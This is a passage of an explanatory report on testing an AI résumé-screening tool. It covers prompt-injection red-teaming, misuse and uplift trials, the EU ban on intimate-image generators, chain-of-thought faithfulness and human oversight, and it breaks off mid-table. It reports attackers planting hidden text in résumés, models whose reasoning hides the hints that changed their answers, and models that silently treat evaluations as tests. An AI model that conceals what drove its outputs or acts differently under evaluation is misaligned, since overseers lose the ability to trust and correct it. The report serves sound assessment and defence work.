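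Later models resisted prompt injection much better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from the July system card for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded against the model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

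That is real progress, but the employer can't assume that attacks on its own hiring tool will never succeed. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3% after 129 failed attacks. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, and a hiring tool from another company may lack the same safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Newer models have appeared since July, and Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection too, so a buyer should ask for the results for the exact version in the product.

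Developers' scores on attacks from past competitions need especially careful interpretation. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a later model that resists those attacks may have been trained on them. Gray Swan plans new competitions every quarter because old attacks quickly become less useful as tests.

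### People and programs as attackers

Programs can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat the same test after every update, but people are better at inventing approaches that no one has programmed. On a selected set of defences and situations, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the people, because their competition had more than 500 participants and a success by any one of them was enough. It also dates from 2025, and the language models that automated attackers use have improved considerably since then.

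Skill seems to be unevenly distributed among human testers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, four of the five families of reusable attacks each came entirely from a single participant. A company that hires two or three testers could easily miss what one unusually inventive person would find. Attack programs may learn to exploit the automatic grader instead of the system, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

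The two approaches work best together. Testers who know how the hiring tool's defences work could spend several days looking for new kinds of attack. A program could then generate hundreds of variations on each attack they found and try them on résumés near the cutoff, and a person would check the apparent successes. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such tests can still underestimate what someone with more time, money or luck could do. Research they cite suggests that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some input exists that will trigger that behaviour. Testing can still make attacks hard enough to deter many people.

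### Can fixed rules replace the assessor's judgement?

Two red teams may reach different conclusions about the same product, and neither may be able to show an auditor exactly how. Huang and colleagues propose an assessment based on fixed rules. They start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and measures against them. An assessor inspects specified files, such as security policies and lists of software components, and scores each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). A program then applies the rules to rate how feasible each attack technique would be, also from 0 to 3, so anyone can trace a rating back to the files behind it.

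Huang and colleagues applied the scheme to five open-source projects, covering 54 attack techniques, but could score only 15 of the full scheme's 62 controls from public files. They also ran 302 formal checks on the rules, and all passed. These checks prove, for example, that every combination of scores produces a rating and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier, but they don't prove that the ratings match what attackers can do.

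The rules still rely on human judgement. People decided which controls count against which techniques, and they still score the files. When two assessors independently scored two of the projects, they agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores and were within one point on 97%. For one project's vulnerability scanning, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2.

The scheme can still reveal gaps that a red team might overlook. Huang and colleagues calculated that raising up to eight controls to full strength in each project would lower a summary score of feasibility and impact by 7% to 18%. In every project, though, at least one technique would keep the highest feasibility rating because other controls were missing. The employer could use a similar review to check how the provider protects its software and model from tampering, which is difficult to test from outside. But the ratings are not probabilities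 and don't account for attackers who adapt, so the employer still has to attack the complete tool to estimate how often hidden text gets an applicant onto the shortlist.

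## How could the system be put to uses it was not meant for?

Testing for attacks would not catch a manager who logs in normally and uploads staff files instead of job applications. The tool would work as designed, and any harm would come from the manager's purpose. This kind of misuse takes three forms, and a search designed for one can easily miss the others.

### Three kinds of diversion

Users may knowingly ask the system for forbidden help. For example, a recruiter might ask the hiring tool to leave out women who seem likely to have children soon. People who do this disguise the request, or reword it after a refusal. The assessor therefore has to start from what someone might want and try the same tactics.

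A well-meaning user may trust the system with work it does badly. A recruiter might feed it applications in Polish, although the provider tested it only in English, and get back a score that looks like any other. The assessor checks what the provider tested, then tries ordinary tasks just outside that range. Watching recruiters for a few days also helps, because people rarely report a habit they don't regard as misuse.

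The deployer may extend the system to a new purpose, such as using a tool that ranks job applicants to choose which staff to dismiss. Tests of the output reveal little about this, because a ranking of staff looks much like a ranking of applicants. The assessor has to read the contract and the sales material, find out which departments have logins, and ask managers what else they would like the tool to do.

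### From a boundary to a misuse case

The system description already states the limits of the intended use. The team now makes them precise enough for anyone to tell whether a particular use falls within them, then considers how someone might exceed each one. For example, someone could give the hiring tool applications in another language, use it to rank current employees, or invite its top ten applicants to interview without reading their applications.

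The team then asks who would gain from each unintended use. A manager who has to cut jobs would get a list that looks objective, and an overworked recruiter would save an afternoon. The provider may also gain, because new uses bring in more licence sales. The employer therefore shouldn't rely on the provider alone to say which uses are risky.

A misuse case is a short account of one unintended use, covering who the person is, what access they have, what they do and what harm results. In an invented example, a department head must cut 20 of 120 jobs. She uploads everyone's résumé, enters an old job advertisement as the vacancy, and dismisses the 20 people with the lowest scores. Several of them are long-serving staff who scored badly because they hadn't updated their résumés for years.

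To test this case, a tester with an ordinary manager's login uploads 120 invented staff files. The tester records whether the tool accepts them, whether it shows a warning, and whether anyone at the employer notices. If the tool rejects the files, the tester removes the obvious signs that they describe current staff and tries again, as a determined manager would. The test should also include a few employees applying for advertised jobs, because a crude block would prevent this legitimate use.

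### How much does the system add?

If a system allows a misuse, the assessor also has to ask what the person could have done without it. Researchers call the difference "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. In its simplest form:

added capability = success rate with the system − success rate with the next-best means

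The department head could rank her staff with a spreadsheet or a public chatbot, so blocking the upload might not prevent much. The recruiter who wants to screen out likely mothers could already do it by hand, but not across 10,000 applications. Here the tool adds speed and scale, which a success rate on a single application would not measure.

Researchers worry that a language model could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a sensitive virology procedure. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models from Anthropic,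 Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how much help a customer could get from the released products.

Four people with AI completed the core of the procedure (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI more than doubling the chance of success. Partial progress points to a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In a model fitted afterwards to the pooled results, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but that interval also includes no effect.

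A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice from the models partly explains the weak result. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. That made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, not 21%. The chat records showed that the models often gave wrong advice, so the trial is also a good example of people relying on a system beyond its competence. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

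How much an AI system helps with misuse also depends on the kind of task. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. An assessor who tested only the computer-based part of a misuse could greatly overestimate how much the system helps with the whole.

Evaluators need to choose the baseline as carefully as the task. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the developer's new model, Beam, with another company's model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. Ten people used each model to write a plan, which an expert scored. This design measures what one more release adds to the tools people already have, but a series of releases that each add little could together add a lot. Groups of ten are also very small. If each plan were scored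 as pass or fail and none passed in one group, at least five would have to pass in the other for the difference to be significant in a standard two-sided test.

Large trials take too long to run before every release. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and that four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running perhaps two such trials a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This would work only where a developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once other people have their own copies of the model.

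### What counts as foreseeable misuse in law

Article 3 of the AI Act limits "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to uses outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", so a provider doesn't have to anticipate every possible misuse. The other system could be a program that automatically sends staff files to the hiring tool.

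The definition sets no probability threshold for foreseeable misuse, so the assessor has to argue from evidence such as past incidents, the ease of the misuse and who would gain from it. Personnel departments commonly handle both hiring and dismissals, so the department head's use of the tool for dismissals is easy to foresee. Its use to pick a jury would be much harder to foresee. Forbidding dismissals in the manual doesn't make that use unforeseeable, and may show that the provider had thought of it. But if the provider's brochure recommended the tool for "workforce reduction", dismissals would be an intended use, not a misuse.

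### The EU's ban on intimate-image generators

In early 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to generate thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes the international outcry that followed. Grok is a general assistant, so a ban on apps built to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes would not have covered it.

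In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the AI Act, and lawmakers added a ban to it. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape* (2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December.

It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The legal text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, forbids providers to release a system in two situations:

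- Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second situation extends the ban to general systems like Grok. A capable image generator remains legal if its safeguards are adequate. The European Union lists possible safeguards in the regulation's introduction, including removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. They must also account for users who try to get around them.

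Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating such material, so they do not break it by generating the material accidentally or by using a poorly protected system for lawful work.

An assessor can turn most of this into tests, but the new provisions don't set a success rate at which an outcome counts as "reproducible". A request that works repeatedly, from several accounts, would be much stronger evidence than a single odd image. Official guidance on the wording is limited. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new ban.

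Testers need legal advice on the tests themselves. Tests with photographs of adults who have explicitly consented fall outside the ban on intimate images. For child sexual abuse material, the ban allows legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defence for it.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and national authorities are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament, reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the Parliament warned that Belgium,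 Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. A first-day count can't show how well the ban will work, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a legal prohibition has made a misuse rare.

### Does a general-purpose system have an intended use?

A chatbot can write poems, check contracts and rank job applicants. Critics object that such a system has no intended use, so nobody can divert it from one. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compare fitting such systems into the law to putting a square peg in a round hole. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, writes that "intended purpose" is a typical concept in product-safety law but "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems.

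A provider can list prohibited uses in a usage policy, but Bertuzzi reports that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses to reduce their own regulatory exposure. A company could forbid the use of its system for hiring decisions and still profit from customers who use it that way.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted those uses. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that many general-purpose providers advertise their products for recruitment and other personnel work, so the draft's standard may be hard for them to meet. The guidelines will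 not be binding even when final. The assessor still has to test whether the system blocks the uses that the provider's policy forbids.

Another reply is that every deployer has a definite use in mind, even if the provider doesn't, and can assess that use. Under the AI Act, an employer that turns a general office assistant into a high-risk tool for ranking staff can take on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the employer could be left to test the tool without the provider's help.

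Assessment by deployers also does little about members of the public who ask a chatbot for forbidden help, because they use the provider's system directly, without going through another organisation. The ban on intimate images covers that case by forbidding an outcome, so it applies whether or not the system has an intended use. That approach suits material that is harmful in almost any setting. It would not work for the department head's list, because a ranking of staff could be used for a training programme as easily as for a round of dismissals, and nobody could tell which from the output alone.

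## Can people understand the system's outputs?

A recruiter is often the last person who could catch a skewed ranking or planted text, but usually has only the tool's recommendation and a few sentences of reasons to go on. Suppose the hiring tool scores an applicant 41 out of 100, with the explanation "Solid technical background, but limited evidence of leadership." Leadership may have had nothing to do with the score, even though the explanation sounds sensible. Before release, the assessor has to find out whether such explanations are true and whether they help recruiters notice mistakes.

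### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a system can mean knowing how the model works inside, knowing why it gave a particular output, or knowing when to doubt an output. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a recruiter who has learned that a hiring tool scrambles two-column résumés knows when to doubt its output, even without knowing anything about its calculations. An engineer who knows every calculation might still not notice that the extraction software had dropped half of an applicant's work history before the model read the file.

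Recruiters mainly need to know when to doubt the tool, and people can judge this to some extent without seeing inside a model. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people questioned an AI model that was right most of the time. In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model had got the question wrong when researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time, but in 40, the participant drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies.

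Knowing why the tool gave an output matters more to the people who have to fix the tool and to a rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision. Knowing how the model works internally is mostly useful to its developer, for instance when investigating behaviour that nobody can explain from outside.

### Models simple enough to read

The surest way to know why a model gave an output is to use a model that people can read. For example, a hypothetical model for scoring job applicants gives 30 points for the required qualification and 5 for each year of experience, and deducts 10 for a career gap of more than a year. An applicant with the qualification, six years' experience and such a gap gets 30 + 30 − 10 = 50. The calculation is itself the explanation, and anyone can redo it. Amsterdam tried a readable model for screening welfare applications.

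Readers can still draw false conclusions from such a model. The deduction may mostly penalise people who took time off to care for children, even though it looks like a judgement about reliability. The points can also be added correctly when the years of experience are wrong. And a points system can't use a cover letter directly. If a language model first turns the letter into a "leadership" rating, people can check the addition but not the rating.

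### Explanations computed afterwards

When people can't follow a model's internal workings, they can use feature attribution to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A simple version deletes one part at a time and records how far the score falls. The result can look precise but be wrong. Suppose a résumé mentions Python under both "skills" and "experience", and a screening model adds 15 points if the word appears at least once. Deleting either mention alone doesn't change the score, so the method assigns each mention zero contribution, even though deleting both would lower the score by 15 points.

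A more elaborate method uses Shapley values, from game theory. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages each part's contribution. Whichever mention of Python comes first contributes 15 points and the other contributes none, so each averages 7.5. The contributions now add up to the correct total, but a recruiter could wrongly conclude that removing one mention would lower the score by 7.5 points.

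A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with a career gap of less than six months, this applicant would have made the shortlist". Anyone with access to the tool can check this by making the change and running the application again. Even a true counterfactual can mislead, because several changes may reverse the same decision. If a different name would also have put the applicant on the shortlist, an explanation that mentions only the career gap omits the more serious problem.

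Asking a language model to write its own counterfactuals is riskier. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Mayne and colleagues that models can't do this reliably, because the changes they suggest are either too large or too small.

### Does stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, reads like an explanation, but it is faithful only if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned a hint when it changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training led a model to exploit such hints more often, its reasoning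 mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. With the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text, models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on a model's size but a great deal on the kind of hint.

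| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

This pattern is awkward for hiring, because an applicant is more likely to plant praise from an important person than a stolen answer key.

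The exact percentages should be given less weight than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment, and Young suggests that more explicit hints partly explain the difference. Classifying the same responses in a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

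Final answers may reveal even less than the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If recruiters see only the final answer, an assessor who checks the reasoning text is checking an explanation that the recruiters never read. The reasoning may also come too late to explain the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which studies the same gap, cites research in which models settled on an answer early and then continued to produce reasoning.

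*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits the hint may indeed describe the other influences correctly. Young also cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that imperfect reasoning can still be highly informative for monitoring. Both points support checking the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an open reference to a planted command, but they don't justify treating the absence of such signs as proof that nothing improper affected the result.

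Arcuschin and colleagues found the same weakness in hiring decisions. Using 1,336 résumés, they changed one detail at a time, such as a name or pronoun, and compared seven models' decisions about whether to interview the candidate. They called an effect an "unverbalized bias" if it was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the detail in no more than 30% of cases where the decision flipped. Five models had such a bias in favour of women, and five in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names. Most effects were between three and five percentage points.

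An example from a similar test on loans shows how convincing the reasoning can be. Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one response, the ratio of debt to income was a decisive problem, while in the other, the same ratio was acceptable because of the applicant's good credit. Neither response cited religion, and a loan officer who read only one of them would have had no reason to object.

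Checking a model's reasoning for bias is also an unreliable way to detect biased outputs. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was mostly below 0.6, so a model can write reasoning that seems unbiased and still make biased decisions.

### Turning internal activity into text

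A model's written reasoning can omit factors that affected its answer, so researchers also try to read its internal activity. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original.

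But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description could help the second model rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check their case studies.

A tool used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found signs that the model was treating some situations as tests, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, these signs appeared more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the written reasoning never referred to a test. The rate in ordinary use was 4%, so a result just above 5% would mean little by itself.

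According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on interpretability tools, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be its main line of defence. Lindsey's team has also shifted away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

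Better tools are becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, an employer that rents access to a model usually can't see its activations, but can ask whether the provider monitors them and what the monitoring has caught.

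### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a true explanation may not make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered four hard questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers.

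Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer than the others did, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. This last comparison was exploratory, so the employer should treat the result as an idea to test.

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions. The freelancers saw an AI model's answer with its step-by-step reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received a model-written list of points to research. Participants' average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and the AI's answers were again right 75% of the time.

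After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one claim in the AI's reasoning may have taken that as support for the AI's conclusion. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing an AI answer, averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

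Everyone in the main experiment saw the AI's reasoning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning caused the misplaced confidence. The participants also knew little about the subjects, whereas recruiters know something about the jobs they fill and so might perform differently. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, most clearly when making decisions. When people were better than the AI, however, the combination usually did better than either alone. The employer can't tell from these studies how its own recruiters would perform.

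### A comprehension test for the hiring tool

The employer should first check whether the tool's explanations are true. In a hypothetical test, the team takes 300 applications with a career gap, makes a copy of each without the gap, and runs both versions through the tool. The decision differs in 30 pairs. Only the copy without the gap is shortlisted in 26 of them, and only the original in the other 4. If the gap made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The gap lowers the shortlisting rate by (26 − 4) ÷ 300, or about seven percentage points.

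The team then reads the explanations for those 30 pairs. If only 6 mention the gap, the tool usually gives recruiters some other reason for a decision that depended on the gap. The team can repeat the test with names, hidden text and anything else that recruiters or applicants suspect of affecting decisions, but will miss any influence that nobody thinks to test.

The second part of the test measures whether the explanations help the people who will use them:

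1. Recruit intended users who had no part in building or choosing the tool. In this example, there are 24 recruiters.
2. Choose 40 of the tool's recommendations, 30 right and 10 wrong, as judged by experienced recruiters who haven't seen its output. The wrong ones should include rejections as well as selections, with causes such as misread dates and hidden text.
3. Keep the explanation that the tool produced for each one. If the team wrote better explanations for the test, it would learn nothing about the real ones.
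4. Divide the recommendations into two halves, each with 5 wrong ones. Show 12 recruiters the explanations for one half only, and the other 12 the explanations for the other half only.
5. Ask the recruiters to accept or question each recommendation at their normal working speed, without telling them how many are wrong.

The results, also invented, might look like this:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
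|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations questioned | 54 of 120 (45%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Right recommendations questioned | 72 of 360 (20%) | 36 of 360 (10%) |
| All judgements that were correct | 342 of 480 (71%) | 366 of 480 (76%) |

The explanations made recruiters more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. Overall accuracy rose only because most of the recommendations were right. A team that looked at overall accuracy, or asked recruiters whether they found the explanations helpful, could easily have concluded that the explanations were a success. But missing a bad recommendation usually does more harm than questioning a good one, so the error detection rate should be the main result. The team still needs the second row, because a recruiter who questioned everything would catch every error.

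The ten-point fall in detection has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so this test can't establish that the explanations reduce detection, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. Errors may also be rarer in real use than the one in four in the test, and recruiters who rarely see one may check less carefully.

The employer can use the same test to compare other ways of presenting the recommendation. It could show reasons for and against each applicant, as in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, or hold back the recommendation until the recruiter has formed an opinion. It could also mark applications whose result changes when the tool runs again. If recruiters still catch few of the errors under every option, the employer shouldn't count their review as protection against these errors. If they catch more, the employer still has to check whether they act on their doubts when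 a deadline is close.

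## Can people correct, overrule or stop the system?

A recruiter who doubts a recommendation must be able to act on that doubt. The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but the EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that just adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the person lacks control over the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. It also describes an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

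### Four conditions for effective oversight

According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person oversees a system effectively only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
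- **Self-control:** they can decide on that action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and no other interest pulls them away from it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they have the power to change it, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over their own actions. A recruiter who is given 15 seconds per application doesn't have that knowledge, so an employer who blames the recruiter for missing an error is blaming someone who doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility.

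Overseers need real causal power, which Sterz and colleagues say they lack if, for example, the stop button doesn't work or their workplace ignores their actions by default. For a tool that only recommends applicants to a university, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. The employer's recruiters can also disregard a recommendation, but unless they can open the rejected applications, they can't correct the tool's mistaken rejections.

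People's aims can conflict even when everyone means well. A manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates can't fully do both when the fairer choice looks like the weaker candidate. Requiring people to explain their decisions may make them pay more attention, but it can backfire if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, because agreeing with it is then less work.

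Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, undermines an overseer's knowledge and self-control. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to focus on something else. If nothing bad happens for a long time, they may become careless. Improving a system can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

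### Control points and safe states

The four conditions concern the person. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes what the system must provide for that person. It defines a controller as an authorised human or other external agent, and a control point as a part of the system's interface where the controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. To take over, the controller needs to observe the system's state, gain access to the right control points and move the system into a safe state.

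A safe state involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control, and does not lead to them. If nobody is sure whether a state is safe, it counts as unsafe. Switching off the hiring tool's model could be unsafe. If the application portal treated everyone without a ranking as rejected, it would turn away every later applicant. In a safe state, new applications would wait for a human reader and no rejection letters would go out.

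ISO/IEC also ask designers to consider the drawbacks of control, including the time and energy it takes and its side effects. Stopping the tool a day before a deadline could leave recruiters with hundreds of unread applications. If the employer has no staff to read them, people will hesitate to use the stop button even if it works well.

### What to check before release

**Time and workload** are the easiest to measure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the system's common mistakes.

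The employer can time its recruiters as they read applications properly, without the tool. If they need three minutes per application and 2,000 applications arrive in the week before a deadline, reading them all would take 100 hours. A single recruiter with 40 hours would have 72 seconds per application, so the employer would know before deployment that one recruiter could not review them all properly.

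To check **authority**, the team can follow a sample of overruled recommendations through a trial and see whether the recruiters' decisions took effect. If a recruiter restored 20 applicants and a manager's spreadsheet later left out 12 of them, the recruiter had little real power. The team should also ask whether recruiters need permission to disagree, and whether disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. If recruiters must give reasons for disagreeing, asking for a short reason for some acceptances too would make the effort more even.

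A recruiter who reads one application at a time can't see that the tool recommends group B less often. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone monitors aggregate results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained. The employer needs to name a person for each kind of oversight and give the recruiter a way to contact the person responsible for systemic oversight.

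The team should run a drill to test how quickly the tool can be stopped. On an ordinary working day, the team tells one recruiter that the shortlist is badly skewed and measures how long it takes until the tool affects no more applicants. In the hazard analysis, only the provider could suspend the tool. If the tool ranks 50 applications an hour and the recruiter needs four hours to reach someone who can suspend it, it ranks another 200 applications in that time. The team should repeat the drill on a Friday evening and check whether rejection letters already queued still go out.

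Finally, the team has to find out **what people can undo**. The employer could hold every rejection letter for a week and keep the original files and rankings so that staff can run a faulty batch again. Taking a job back from someone is much harder, so any check that might change the result has to happen before the offer.

### When review adds errors

A review that passes all these checks can still make decisions worse. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) distinguishes two mistakes reviewers make, leaving wrong advice uncorrected and "correcting" advice that was right.

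Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to analyse how a reviewer decides whether to overrule a system's recommendation. Each recommendation arouses some suspicion, and the reviewer overrules it when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations usually arouse more suspicion than right ones, but not always. The reviewer's accuracy therefore depends on how well they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and on where the threshold lies. A lower threshold catches more errors but also overrules more good recommendations.

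Suppose the hiring tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors and leaves 20, but also wrongly overrules 10% of the 950 right ones, which adds 95. The review therefore raises the total from 50 errors to 115.

The review reduces the total only if it adds fewer than 30 errors. The highest tolerable rate of wrongful overruling is therefore:

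detection rate × wrong recommendations ÷ right recommendations = 0.6 × 50 ÷ 950 ≈ 3.2%

The next table compares ways of arranging the review. All its numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
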